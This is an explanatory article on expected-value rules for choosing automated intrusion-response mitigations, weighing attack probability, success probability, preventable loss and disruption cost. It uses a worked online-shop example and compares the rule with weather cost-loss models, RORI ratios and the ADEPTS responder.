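# Expected-utility rules for choosing security mitigations under uncertain success and disruption cost

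## What an automated system decides when it responds to a threat

Intrusion response is the part of computer security that begins when there are signs that an attack is under way. Detection software watches network traffic or system logs and raises an alarm, and a person or program then decides what to do. A mitigation is a measure meant to stop or limit the attack, such as blocking an address, isolating a server from the network, patching a flaw or shutting down a service. An automated responder is software that chooses a mitigation and carries it out without waiting for a person.

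Choosing a response is hard because the evidence is incomplete and every mitigation does some harm. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) describes the goal as restoring a secure, working system quickly and at the least operational cost, when log files and alerts reveal only part of the attack. Blocking an address may cut off a customer, and isolating a server stops it from taking orders. The defender is certain to cause some harm, even though the suspected attack may not exist.

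An automated system's options should include doing nothing. Booker and Musman (2020), in *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response*, treat defence as a sequence of moves in which "no operation" is always available, and they warn that hurried responses can do more damage than the attack. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, analysed a detector with known error rates, assuming that missing an intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. Ignoring every alarm had the lowest expected cost if fewer than about 7 in 100 million attempts to use the system were intrusions. If more than about 7 in 1,000 were, it was best to treat every attempt as an intrusion. It was best to respond only to alarms when the rate was between those two figures.

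This approach dates from around 2000. In 1998 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, sponsored the first comprehensive test of intrusion detectors, which scored them on the share of intrusions they caught and how often they raised false alarms. In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, Lee, Fan and colleagues argued that a detector should minimise total cost and not just errors, an idea they borrowed from credit card and mobile phone fraud detection. They concluded that if responding to an intrusion would cost more than the damage it would cause, the system should log it and usually do nothing more.

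### Why speed pushes the choice toward software

Human analysts can take hours to respond to an attack, especially at night. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) reconstructed a November 2021 break-in at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research centre at the University of Illinois. At 03:42 the attacker found a database that one user account could open without a password. The first alarm came at 03:44, when the compromised server began scanning outside machines. An analyst cut the server off at 07:11, after the attacker had used it to guess passwords over more than 5,000 connections. The centre's automatic blocking system had already stopped the same attacker's scans for other vulnerable machines inside the network. A rule that isolated the server at the first alarm would have saved nearly three and a half hours,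 but such a rule is justified only if one alarm is good enough evidence for isolating a server.

CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal intruders took 29 minutes on average in 2025 to move beyond the first system they reached, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports that the median time between a break-in and the hand-off of access to a second criminal group fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, partly because some intruders install the second group's tools during the break-in itself. The hand-off time therefore does not measure how soon the damage comes. The FBI's *Countershift 01*, a guide for organisations, concludes that a response which waits for the usual approvals may arrive after the attacker has finished. It advises organisations to decide in advance which protections act automatically, and to begin with narrow, reversible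 ones because automatic action can interrupt legitimate work.

In *Machine Speed is a lie*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, writing as MalwareTech (2026), disputes the claim that only artificial intelligence can counter fast automated attacks. He points out that such attacks are decades old. In 2003, the number of machines infected by the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached nearly every vulnerable system in under ten minutes. His objection concerns the kind of software used to respond more than the need for it. An automated responder need not use artificial intelligence; it can be a fixed rule that blocks an address after a certain number of failed logins.

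Some attacks are slow. In the incidents behind Kutscher's figures, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, or 122 days in espionage cases. In such cases, waiting an hour for an analyst probably does little harm. The case for letting software decide is strongest when most of the loss would occur before a person could review the threat.

### The four quantities

In this invented example, a server at an online shop raises an alarm. The evidence suggests a 0.3 probability that an attack is under way, and an attack would cost the shop $200,000 if nobody stopped it. The responder can do nothing or choose one of three mitigations.

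| Option | Success probability (s) | Disruption cost (C) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | $0 |
| Block one address | 0.3 | $1,000 |
| Isolate the server | 0.9 | $30,000 |
| Shut the shop | 0.99 | $80,000 |

The attack probability, q, is the probability that an attack is under way, given the evidence. For the shop, q = 0.3. This value is the same in every row of the table because it doesn't depend on the response.

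The success probability, s, is the probability that a mitigation prevents the loss, given that the attack is real. It is only 0.3 here because blocking one address fails if the attacker has another. (In this row, s happens to equal q, the probability that there is an attack at all.) Even a well-matched defence may fail, as *Toward an Intent-Based and Ontology-Driven Autonomic Security Response* (2025) stresses, because success depends on implementation details and a changing environment. The paper compares ending a malicious process with rebooting the whole machine. Both target the same weak point, but they differ in cost and effect, and the difference depends partly on whether the intruder has a foothold that survives a restart.

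The preventable loss, or security benefit, B, is the loss that a successful mitigation avoids compared with doing nothing. For the shop, B = $200,000. B can be much smaller than the total damage of an attack. If an intruder has already copied half of the customer records, no mitigation can undo that, so B includes only the loss from the other half.

The disruption cost, C, is the operational cost of a mitigation to legitimate work. The shop pays it whether or not the attack is real. Isolating the server costs $30,000 in lost orders and staff time even if a backup job triggered the alarm. Lee and colleagues noted that cutting off a legitimate user can do the same damage as a denial-of-service attack, which makes a service unavailable. How long the disruption lasts also matters. In *Optimal countermeasures selection against cyber attacks*, Nespoli, Papamartzivanos and colleagues contrast short-term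 reactions such as blocking a port, which an administrator can easily reverse, with lasting ones such as a patch, which somebody has to maintain.

The literature uses "operational cost" in two senses. Lee and colleagues use it for the computing time and resources that a detector consumes as it examines traffic. The more recent papers on response use it for the burden of the response itself, which is the sense that matters for C. The detector's computing time and resources can be left out of the choice between mitigations, because the shop has already used them by the time the alarm sounds and no option recovers them.

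### What an attack probability of 0.3 means

A false alarm is an alert raised when there is no attack. Security staff often distinguish two kinds. In the first, the detector flags harmless activity as an attack. In the second, which Yang and colleagues call a benign trigger, the detector correctly identifies the event it was designed to detect, but the event has a legitimate explanation, such as a weak encryption key on a machine that is about to be retired. An automated response to either kind has no benefit. At the supercomputing centre, the automatic blocking system handled 44.9% of alerts between December 2020 and July 2022, and roughly two in five of those alerts were benign triggers. Some came from security vendors scanning the network, so blocking them may have done little harm.

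The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on the base rate, the proportion of all events that are attacks. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. A detector that flagged all 20, along with one in every 100,000 harmless records, would raise about 10 false alarms a day, and two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it instead flagged one harmless record in 1,000, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms would be real. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy alone, without considering how rare attacks are.

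Real networks have the same problem. Of the 14.4 million alerts that Yang and colleagues sorted by cause, 1,114 belonged to successful attacks, about one in 13,000. Nearly all of these seem to come from the break-in of November 2021, which set off 1,101 alerts. The data cover a single research centre with an unusually open network, and the researchers could not explain 24% of the alerts, which may include attacks that the staff missed. Still, the average alert there would justify a q thousands of times smaller than 0.3. The shop's alarm must rest on much stronger evidence, perhaps several independent signs of trouble on the same machine. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) still lists the low base rate among the main causes of alert fatigue, in which analysts have more alarms than they can properly examine.

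Another 27% of the centre's alerts came from real attackers whose attempts failed. Whether these should count toward q depends on what B measures. If B is set at the $200,000 loss from a successful theft, q must be the probability of an attack that would cause that loss, which excludes attempts that would have failed anyway. Including every failed scan in q while keeping B at $200,000 would make any mitigation look far better than it is.

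A detector is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the events to which it assigns 30% turn out to be attacks. Many detectors give scores between 0 and 1 that look like probabilities but aren't. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, describe such scores as frequently miscalibrated. The usual fix, which they applied to two detectors on a public test dataset, is to fit a curve that converts raw scores into observed frequencies. This works only while conditions stay similar. A curve fitted to data in which attacks are common will overstate q on a network where they are rare.

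A detector can be calibrated without being informative. If it assigned every event the base rate of attacks as its probability, it would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish an attack from a backup job.

### Expected value and expected utility

The responder can combine these probabilities and costs by calculating each option's expected value, which is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If the shop does nothing, it has a 0.3 chance of losing $200,000 and a 0.7 chance of losing nothing, so its expected loss is 0.3 × $200,000 + 0.7 × $0 = $60,000. This is the average amount it would lose per alarm over a long run of similar alarms, which an automated responder may well face.

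An average treats one loss of $200,000 as equal to twenty losses of $10,000. Many owners would disagree, because they could absorb the small losses one after another, while the large one might close the business. Expected utility accounts for this by replacing each sum of money with a number, the utility, that expresses how good or bad the outcome is for the owner, and then averaging those numbers. Suppose the owner sets the utility of losing $10,000 at −1. If utility were proportional to money, losing $200,000 would have a utility of −20, but an owner who fears for the business might set it at −40. Doing nothing then has an expected utility of 0.3 × −40 = −12, twice as bad as the −6 that money alone would give.

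Utilities do not have to be based on money. In a small simulated network, Booker and Musman gave the defender 10 points for each step without a compromised target, and deducted 800 points when a target was compromised, 30 for resetting one intermediate machine and 50 for resetting everything. Losing a target therefore counted as much as sixteen full resets. They describe the numbers as somewhat arbitrary. In actual use, the people who run the system would set them according to how much disruption they will accept to avoid a given harm.

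When every possible loss is small relative to the owner's resources, money and utility rank the options in nearly the same order, so dollar figures are enough to choose between them. A national retailer facing a possible $200,000 loss could use dollar figures, but a family business with $150,000 in the bank could not.

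## The basic rule: expected loss prevented minus disruption cost

Suppose the online shop belongs to a national retailer, so that dollars adequately measure every outcome. The responder can then compare a mitigation with doing nothing by taking the difference between the average losses in the two cases.

The expected loss from doing nothing is qB, or $60,000. If the responder acts, the shop pays C whether or not the attack is real. If the attack is real, the shop also loses B when the mitigation fails, which has probability 1 − s. The expected loss from acting is therefore q(1 − s)B + C. The figures for isolating the server are as follows.

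| Outcome | Probability | Loss after isolating | Loss after doing nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack is real, isolation works | 0.27 | $30,000 | $200,000 |
| Attack is real, isolation fails | 0.03 | $230,000 | $200,000 |
| No attack | 0.70 | $30,000 | $0 |
| Average loss | | $36,000 | $60,000 |

The difference between the two averages is the net benefit:

qB − [q(1 − s)B + C] = q × s × B − C

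The term q × s × B is the expected loss prevented. For isolating the server, it is 0.3 × 0.9 × $200,000 = $54,000. Subtracting the $30,000 disruption cost leaves an expected net benefit of $24,000.

A mitigation can have a positive net benefit even if it usually doesn't help. Isolating the server leaves the shop worse off in 73 of every 100 such alarms, because there is no attack in 70 of them and isolation fails in 3. Each of these 73 isolations wastes $30,000. In each of the other 27, the shop comes out $170,000 ahead, which more than makes up for the waste. A manager who judged the responder by how often its isolations were necessary might well switch it off, which would be a mistake on these figures.

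### Action thresholds

Setting the net benefit to zero gives the action threshold, the attack probability above which a mitigation is better than doing nothing:

q > C / (sB)

Solving for s instead gives the lowest success probability that would justify the mitigation:

s > C / (qB)

| Mitigation | Expected loss prevented | Net benefit | Threshold for q | Threshold for s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
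| Block one address | $18,000 | +$17,000 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Isolate the server | $54,000 | +$24,000 | 0.167 | 0.5 |
| Shut the shop | $59,400 | −$20,600 | 0.404 | 1.33 |

No probability can reach 1.33, so at q = 0.3 even a perfectly reliable shutdown would cost more than it saved.

A mitigation that is better than doing nothing may still be worse than another mitigation. To compare a stronger, costlier mitigation with a weaker, cheaper one, the responder divides the extra cost by the extra loss prevented when the attack is real:

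q > (C₂ − C₁) / ((s₂ − s₁)B)

Isolating costs $29,000 more than blocking, and its probability of success is 0.6 higher, so it is the better choice when q is above 29,000 / 120,000 = 0.242. Between 0.167 and 0.242, isolating is better than doing nothing but worse than blocking. At q = 0.2, isolating has a net benefit of $6,000 and blocking has one of $11,000. The best policy for the shop is to do nothing when q is below 0.017, block the address when q is between 0.017 and 0.242, and isolate the server when q is higher. Shutting the shop is never best, even when an attack is certain, because it costs $50,000 more than isolating and the 0.09 increase in the probability of success is worth at most $18,000.

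The loss B also has a threshold. At q = 0.3, isolating beats blocking when B exceeds about $161,000. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, calls such a figure a switching value and asks analysts to report one for any option they prefer. The true loss could be almost a fifth below the $200,000 estimate without changing the choice.

### The same rule in weather forecasting

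Weather forecasters have long used nearly the same calculation, called the cost-loss model. Someone who would lose L in bad weather can pay C beforehand to avoid the loss. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the model to Ångström's work in 1922 and derives its rule. If bad weather has probability q, protecting costs C and not protecting costs qL on average, so protecting is worthwhile when q is greater than C/L.

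Richardson collects estimates of C/L from earlier studies: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. The last figure means that a road authority should grit the roads whenever the chance of ice is above one in eight. The shop's threshold for isolating a server is similar, at one in six.

In this simple version, protection always works. Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001), in *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts*, divide the loss into a part that protection can prevent and a part that it can't, so the threshold becomes C divided by only the preventable part. Replacing the preventable part with sB gives the security rule. The two rules match only on average, because their protection removes a known share of the loss every time, whereas isolating a server removes either all of B or none of it.

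Researchers still use the model. *GenCast* (2023) applied it to forecasts from a machine-learning weather model, to measure their value to people with different costs and losses. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) gives C/L as the best threshold for a perfectly calibrated forecast, though the study measured the forecast's potential value over a range of thresholds.

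Weather forecasting also shows that no single threshold suits every user. Richardson examined a forecast that simply predicted rain or no rain five days ahead. It was worth up to 40% as much as a perfect forecast to users with a C/L of about 0.3, but nothing to users above 0.6 or below 0.2. All users gained more when they received probabilities and each applied their own C/L as the threshold. An intrusion detector that raises an alarm at a fixed score has the same weakness, because it in effect applies one threshold to every mitigation, while the shop needs 0.017 for blocking and 0.242 for isolating.

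Axelsson imagined two detectors, one for which two-thirds of alarms are real and one for which about 2% are. With B, s and C as before, an alarm from the better detector would justify isolating the server, while one from the worse detector would barely justify blocking an address, with a net benefit of about $180, and nothing more disruptive. So a detector with many false alarms can still be useful if the responder uses it to trigger only mitigations with a low disruption cost.

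### What the rule takes for granted

Richardson notes that the cost-loss model requires a number for every consequence and a user who cares only about the long-run average. The net-benefit rule has the same requirements when it uses dollars, so the user must value lost orders, stolen records and staff time in dollars.

The rule also subtracts C whether the attack is real or the alarm is false. If a real attack would have taken the server offline for just as long as isolation, the shop would lose those orders either way, and isolation would add $30,000 of disruption only when the alarm was false. The net benefit would then rise to $54,000 − 0.7 × $30,000 = $33,000, and the threshold would fall from 0.167 to 0.143. When the added disruption differs between real attacks and false alarms, the responder needs a separate cost for each.

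Multiplying s by B assumes that the chance of success does not depend on how much damage the attack would do. Suppose half of the attacks would cost $50,000 and half $350,000, so the average is still $200,000. If isolation always stops the small ones but only 80% of the large ones, its average success rate is still 0.9, but it prevents $165,000 per real attack instead of $180,000, and the net benefit falls to $19,500. Skilled attackers probably do more damage and are harder to stop, so the simple product is likely to overstate the loss prevented.

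A mitigation that is never carried out affects the threshold differently from one that is carried out but fails. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, study weather warnings that people follow only some of the time. When people ignore a warning, they pay nothing for protection but remain exposed to the loss. For the shop, this would be like an isolation command that never reaches the network switch. If one command in five never arrived, the net benefit would fall by a fifth, to $19,200, but the threshold would stay at 0.167, because the shop would avoid the disruption cost whenever it lost the protection. A low s is worse because the shop pays for the disruption even when the attack goes ahead, so the threshold rises.

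The rule treats each alarm as a one-time decision. In practice, an analyst could check the logs first, or reconnect the server an hour later if the alarm proved false. The formula q × s × B − C omits the value of these options.

The assumption that fits security worst is that the rule has no effect on the attack. Gritting a road doesn't make ice more likely, but an attacker who learns that the shop isolates its server at 0.242 can stay just below that level or fake the signs of an attack so that the shop disconnects itself. Even in forecasting, a rule can alter its own inputs. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* includes a penalty for the trust that users lose after repeated false alarms. Similarly, the shop's staff might start overriding the responder after several needless isolations.

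### Net benefit and ratios

Many published methods rank mitigations by the ratio of benefit to cost instead of the difference. *Heuristic Approach Towards Countermeasure Selection using Attack Graphs* (2019) describes several, including NICE, a system for protecting virtual machines in a cloud, which selects the mitigation with the best return on investment. For the shop, the two rules lead to different choices. Blocking yields a net $17,000 for $1,000 of disruption, a return of $17 per dollar. Isolating yields a net $24,000 for $30,000 of disruption, a return of $0.80 per dollar. A responder that followed the ratio would block the address and give up $7,000 in net benefit.

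One of the main ratios in research on intrusion response is the Return on Response Investment, or RORI. Kheir, Cuppens-Boulahia and colleagues introduced it in 2010 in *A service dependency model for cost-sensitive intrusion response*. The original formula is:

RORI = [(ICb − RC) − OC] / (CD + OC) × 100

ICb is the impact of the intrusion if nobody responds, and RC is the combined impact of the intrusion and the response. OC is the operational cost of setting up and deploying the response, and CD is its collateral damage, the harm it adds that is unrelated to the intrusion. If RC includes CD, the numerator is the net benefit and the denominator is C. The index is then 1,700% for blocking and 80% for isolating.

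Gonzalez-Granadillo, Ponchel and colleagues (2014), in *Combining Technical and Financial Impacts for Countermeasure Selection*, point out that this index has no value for doing nothing, because both lines are then zero. It also takes no account of the size of the organisation, and its inputs are hard to estimate in absolute terms. They use an improved version:

RORI = [(ALE × RM) − ARC] / (ARC + AIV) × 100

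ALE is the annual loss expectancy, the yearly cost of attacks without the mitigation. RM (risk mitigation) is the share of that loss the mitigation removes. ARC is the annual response cost, including direct costs and disruption. AIV is the annual infrastructure value, the yearly cost of the security equipment and services already in place. The numerator is again a net benefit, now for a year instead of a single alarm, and the formula correctly gives doing nothing a score of zero.

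The infrastructure value (AIV) in the denominator is a problem because it affects the ranking even though no mitigation changes it. When AIV is very large, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the index gives the same ranking as net benefit. With a small AIV, the index is close to a plain return per dollar. If the shop has one alarm like this a year, blocking ranks first when AIV is below about $69,400 and isolating ranks first above that. A firewall licence that costs the shop the same under every option could therefore change which one ranks first.

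Gonzalez-Granadillo and colleagues worked through a similar case with the security company Cassidian. An organisation had protected 900 of its 2,700 workstations against malware, and an unprotected one became infected. The expected loss was €100,000 a year, and the infrastructure value was €75,000.

| Mitigation | Yearly cost | Share of loss removed | Net benefit | RORI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
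| Do nothing | €0 | 0 | €0 | 0% |
| Protect the infected machine | €17 | 0.01 | €983 | 1.31% |
| Protect 1,100 more machines | €18,700 | 0.39 | €20,300 | 21.66% |
| Protect all 1,800 | €40,600 | 0.65 | €24,400 | 21.11% |

They chose to protect 1,100 machines because that option had the highest RORI. By their own figures, protecting all 1,800 would have been worth €4,100 more a year. The larger option would have had the highest RORI if they had set the infrastructure value at €90,000. With no infrastructure value, the highest RORI would have come from protecting the one infected machine, which returns about €58 for each euro spent.

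Ratios are the right tool when separate projects share a limited budget. Pannell Discussions' *322. NPV versus BCR part 1*, a post on an economics blog, recommends ranking such projects by benefit-cost ratio. Suppose thirty of the retailer's servers raise unrelated alarms, all with the shop's figures, and managers will accept only $30,000 of disruption in total. Isolating one server would use the full $30,000 and yield a net benefit of $24,000. Blocking an address on each of the thirty would also use $30,000 but yield $510,000. Without the limit, isolating all thirty would be best, yielding $720,000.

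As a comment under the post suggests, net benefit can also be used with the limit if each dollar of the scarce allowance is counted as more than a dollar. If each is counted as two, blocking scores $16,000 and isolating scores −$6,000, so the responder blocks on every server. With a larger allowance, the best plan may be to isolate some servers and only block on others. For such choices, Pannell Discussions' *324. NPV versus BCR part 3* recommends integer programming, which searches for the best set of whole options within a budget.

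A responder facing a single alarm usually has no such budget and can choose only one of its options. Smith and Barker (1999), in *Benefit-cost ratio*, describe the ratio as inaccurate in that situation. The usual fix, which the textbook chapter *Ranking Projects* sets out for rates of return, is to compare the differences between pairs of options. Moving from blocking to isolating prevents another $36,000 of expected loss for another $29,000 of disruption, so it is worthwhile. Moving from isolating to a shutdown prevents another $5,400 for $50,000, so it isn't. The comparison therefore favors isolating, as net benefit does.

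According to *The Green Book 2026*, listing an item as a reduced benefit instead of a cost changes the ratio but not the net value. Economists disagree about whether this is a reason to avoid ratios. *Benefit‐Cost Ratios*, an article in a water-engineering journal, considers most such classifications arbitrary and recommends giving up the ratio for serious work. Pannell Discussions calls the problem a myth, because only costs that come out of the limited budget belong in the denominator. That is a good answer where there is a limited budget, but a single alarm doesn't have one, so the analyst has no rule for choosing which costs to divide by. Suppose $29,000 of the cost of isolating the server is lost orders and the other $1,000 is staff time. If the analyst subtracts the lost orders from the benefit, the return on isolating jumps from 0.8 to 24 per dollar and exceeds the return on blocking,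 even though the net benefit of isolating is still $24,000.

### Combining mitigations

The responder could also block the address and isolate the server together. The shop can save the same $200,000 only once, so the two net benefits can't be added to get $41,000. The extra benefit of blocking depends on how often it would stop an attack that isolation had missed.

If isolation and blocking fail independently, both fail with probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. Together they have s = 0.93 and cost $31,000, so their net benefit is 0.3 × 0.93 × $200,000 − $31,000 = $24,800. Adding blocking to isolation raises the net benefit by $800, although blocking alone would have a net benefit of $17,000. If isolation already stops everything that blocking would stop, s stays at 0.9 and adding blocking lowers the net benefit by its full cost of $1,000. In the most favourable case, blocking works every time isolation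 fails, so s rises to 1 and adding blocking raises the net benefit by $5,000.

In general, adding a second mitigation is worth

q × (s of both together − s of the first) × B − C of the second

Blocking is worth adding only if it stops at least one in six of the attacks that get past isolation. It would stop three in ten if the two mitigations succeeded or failed independently, but that is often a poor assumption. Both interrupt the attacker's connection, so an intruder who has already planted a program to delete files on a timer could defeat both.

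The literature on RORI deals with overlap in a similar way. Gonzalez Granadillo, Garcia-Alfaro and Debar (2015), in *Using a 3D Geometrical Model to Improve Accuracy*, add up the costs of combined mitigations and treat their joint effect as the probability that at least one of them works. They estimate overlap by representing an attack as a volume whose three dimensions are user accounts, network channels and resources such as servers and files. Each mitigation covers part of this volume, and mitigations overlap where they cover the same part. Debar (2015), in *Towards a Quantitative Approach to Attack Response*, calculates the saving from two mitigations as the sum of their separate savings minus the part that overlaps.

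Debar applies this to a mobile payment service run by the telecoms company Orange. Calculated from the published figures, the net benefit is about €870 a year for asking users for a second proof of identity and about €680 for capping transaction size. Using both gives only about €910, so the cap adds roughly €40. RORI and net benefit favour the same pair here, as expected when the infrastructure value is €2,600 and no single mitigation costs more than €60.

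RORI and net benefit rank the mitigations differently in his other case, a college network infected with two kinds of malware. The infrastructure value is €3,100, and the mitigations cost between €800 and €2,000. RORI is highest for the combination of installing antivirus software and blocking the internet domains from which the attackers control infected machines. Adding software patches lowers RORI from 189% to 178% but raises the net benefit by about €1,700 a year, to roughly €10,900.

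Debar also lists cruder approximations, such as averaging the two success rates and the two costs. For the shop, this would give s = 0.6 and a cost of $15,500. Both are lower than the figures for isolation alone, which makes no sense when the shop is isolating the server and taking another measure as well.

The number of combinations grows quickly, and ten mitigations can form 1,023. Gonzalez Granadillo and colleagues describe one shortcut, which is to combine only mitigations with an above-average RORI. On the college network, making all shared folders read-only had a RORI of 52% against an average of 53%, and Debar's table of combinations leaves it out. But a mitigation with a modest RORI may be the best addition to a strong one if it stops attacks the strong one misses. A safer shortcut is to start with the best single mitigation and keep adding whichever one raises the net benefit most.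 Even this can miss a pair that works well only together.

### An "expected utility" formula without the attack

Vieira, Koch and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomic Intrusion Response in Distributed Computing using Big Data*, describe an automated responder for cloud systems that selects mitigations by what they call expected utility. They begin with the standard definition, but in the formula that the responder uses, the score of a mitigation is

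p / (c + t + 1)

where p is the probability that it works, c is its cost and t is the time it takes. They first rescale the costs so that the lowest in the system's records becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and they do the same with the times. If several attacks are under way, the responder adds up each mitigation's scores against all of them and chooses the highest total.

The formula is an expected utility that gives a successful mitigation a utility of 1 / (c + t + 1) and a failed one a utility of zero. Cost therefore matters only when the mitigation works, and a high-cost failure is rated no worse than a low-cost one or than doing nothing. Every mitigation with any chance of working scores above zero, so a responder using the formula would never choose to do nothing.

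The score does not include the attack probability or the preventable loss. With time left out, the shop's options score 0.30 for blocking, 0.66 for isolating and 0.50 for shutting down. Isolating ranks first, which is correct at q = 0.3. But the scores would stay the same at q = 0.001, where isolating the server has a net benefit of −$29,820.

Leaving loss out of the formula matters most when there are several attacks. In an example from Vieira and colleagues, mitigation A has a 0.1 chance of stopping the first attack and a 0.5 chance of stopping the second, while mitigation B has chances of 0.2 and 0.4. The formula favours A, by 0.275 to 0.251. Yet before costs are subtracted, B prevents more loss whenever the first attack threatens a larger loss than the second. If the first attack targeted customer records and the second were only a nuisance, the formula could easily lead to the wrong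 choice.

Rescaling causes two further problems. Since c and t each run from 0 to 1, they can divide a mitigation's score by at most three, so a mitigation more than three times as likely to work as another always scores higher, whatever it costs. The scores also depend on options that nobody would choose, which have no effect on the choice under the net-benefit rule. Suppose the shop adds the option of rebuilding every computer it owns, at a cost of $1 million. The other costs are now small relative to the maximum. The score for isolating rises to 0.87 and the score for shutting down to 0.92, so the responder would shut the shop, at a net benefit of −$20,600.

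In Vieira and colleagues' tests, c + t + 1 ranges only from 1.01 to 1.05 across the five mitigations whose settings they list. Cost and time could therefore hardly affect the scores, and the mitigation most likely to work ranks first even though it costs five times as much as the cheapest. They report only processing times and the formula's scores, which can't show whether a mitigation prevented more loss than it caused.

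## Estimating whether a mitigation will work and what it saves

The online shop's success probabilities and $200,000 loss are invented. A real defender has to estimate s and B, and must first decide what counts as success. Only real attacks count, so a false alarm that stops after a mitigation is not a success. Stopping an attack that would have failed anyway is not a success either, because s is measured against what would have happened if the responder had done nothing. The estimate also has to cover a stated period, such as the 24 hours after the alarm, because almost any block works for the first minute.

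In the "doing nothing" case, only the responder does nothing. An analyst may still end the attack, so B should leave out any loss the analyst would have prevented. The shop's $200,000 is the loss if nobody steps in. If an analyst would end the attack by morning, after $120,000 of damage, B is $120,000. The net benefit of isolating the server then falls from $24,000 to $2,400, and blocking the address becomes the better choice because it is still worth $9,800.

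### Delays, late mitigations and second routes

Some mitigations only delay the attacker. Suppose an intruder needs ten hours to copy the shop's customer records, and each hour of copying costs the shop $20,000. Blocking the intruder's address stops the copying for two hours, until the intruder finds another address. If nobody else intervenes, the shop still loses $200,000, just two hours later, so the block saves nothing. If an analyst ends the attack six hours after the alarm, the intruder gets four hours of copying instead of six, so the block saves $40,000. In both cases, the block would look like a complete success if measured only over the first two hours.

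A mitigation can also work as intended but too late to prevent the loss. Suppose the intruder copies all the records at once, and in 40% of real attacks has finished before the alarm. The responder can't tell whether this has happened. If isolation cuts the connection 95% of the time, it prevents the theft in 0.6 × 0.95 = 57% of real attacks. With s at 0.57 and B at $200,000, the expected loss prevented per real attack is $114,000. An analyst could get the same figure by leaving s at 0.95 and lowering B to its average of $120,000. Using both 0.57 and $120,000 would count the lateness twice and give $68,400.

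When a patch closes one of two routes into a server, attackers can switch to the other. If 70% of attackers try the patched flaw first, and half of those then find the other route, the patch has an s of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. A log of attempts on the patched flaw would overstate s, because every attempt in it would have failed.

### Partial success

Many mitigations prevent only part of the loss. The rule can allow for this by replacing s × B with the average saving per real attack, which is found by multiplying each possible saving by its probability and adding the results. The figures for isolating the server might be as follows.

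| Result of isolation in a real attack | Probability | Loss prevented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stops the attack in time | 0.60 | $200,000 |
| Stops it halfway | 0.25 | $100,000 |
| Makes no difference | 0.10 | $0 |
| Provokes the intruder into deleting files | 0.05 | −$100,000 |
| Average | | $140,000 |

At q = 0.3, the expected loss prevented is $42,000 and the net benefit is $12,000. The average saving is the same as with s = 0.7 and B = $200,000. If the shop's staff recorded both full and partial successes as "worked", they would estimate s at 0.85 and overstate the average saving by $30,000.

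### Learning from earlier responses

An automated responder can adjust its estimates based on the results of its past mitigations. Foo, Wu and colleagues built one at Purdue University and describe it in *ADEPTS* (2005). The responder works from a graph of the intermediate goals an attacker might reach, such as opening a command shell on the web server.

When an alarm arrives, ADEPTS estimates how likely it is that the attacker has reached each goal. It combines the detector's confidence with the evidence for the earlier goals that lead to that one. If any one of several earlier goals would be enough, it uses the highest of their likelihoods, and if the attacker needs all of them, it uses the lowest. In its most conservative setting, ADEPTS acts only at goals that the attacker has probably reached and that lead directly to goals not yet reached. More aggressive settings add goals with weaker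 evidence.

At each of these points, ADEPTS scores the available mitigations:

score = a × effectiveness − b × disruptiveness

The operator sets the weights a and b. ADEPTS carries out the mitigation with the highest score, unless that score is below a cut-off. In that case it looks for a mitigation at the next goal on the attacker's path.

The score resembles net benefit, with effectiveness in place of s and disruptiveness in place of C. The two would rank mitigations identically if a equalled q × B and b × disruptiveness equalled C. But a is a setting for the whole system, so it does not rise when an attack is more likely or threatens a larger loss. The likelihood of attack affects only where ADEPTS looks for mitigations.

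ADEPTS updates its estimate of each mitigation's effectiveness with experience. If later alarms suggest that the attacker has got past a mitigation, ADEPTS lowers the estimate. The reduction is a fixed fraction if the attacker must have come that way, and smaller if there was another route. When a mitigation expires or an administrator switches it off, ADEPTS treats the absence of further alarms as a sign of success and raises the estimate by a fixed percentage (10% in the tests).

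Foo and colleagues tested ADEPTS on a mock online bookshop with two web servers, a database, a bank and a warehouse. The shop started with 1,000 points and lost some for each service that became unavailable and each security breach. For example, it lost 10 points if customers couldn't browse and 100 if their data leaked. When an attacker tried to steal customer data, the shop kept far more points with ADEPTS than with no response or with the detectors' built-in responses. ADEPTS stopped this attack at the first step when the attacker's moves were at least four seconds apart, but only at the last step when there was no delay between them. ADEPTS made little difference against a flood of traffic.

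ADEPTS also improved with repetition. The first time an attacker set out to vandalise the website, five mitigations failed, including blocking the attacker's address and restarting the web server software. The attacker had tampered with the site's files by the time ADEPTS rebooted the machine. By the sixth run, it rebooted the machine as soon as the attacker opened a shell.

A test like this can measure B directly, because researchers can run the same attack with and without the responder. *Automated adaptive intrusion containment in systems of interacting services* (Wu, Foo and colleagues, 2007), a longer account of the system, lists the points lost in an attack that placed a fraudulent order. The shop lost 200 points without ADEPTS. With ADEPTS, it lost 50 before the mitigation took effect and another 30 because ADEPTS restarted the web server. The mitigation therefore prevented a loss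 of 150 points, at a disruption cost of 30. In early runs of the vandalism attack, however, the shop did slightly worse with ADEPTS than with no response, because the mitigations caused disruption without stopping the attack.

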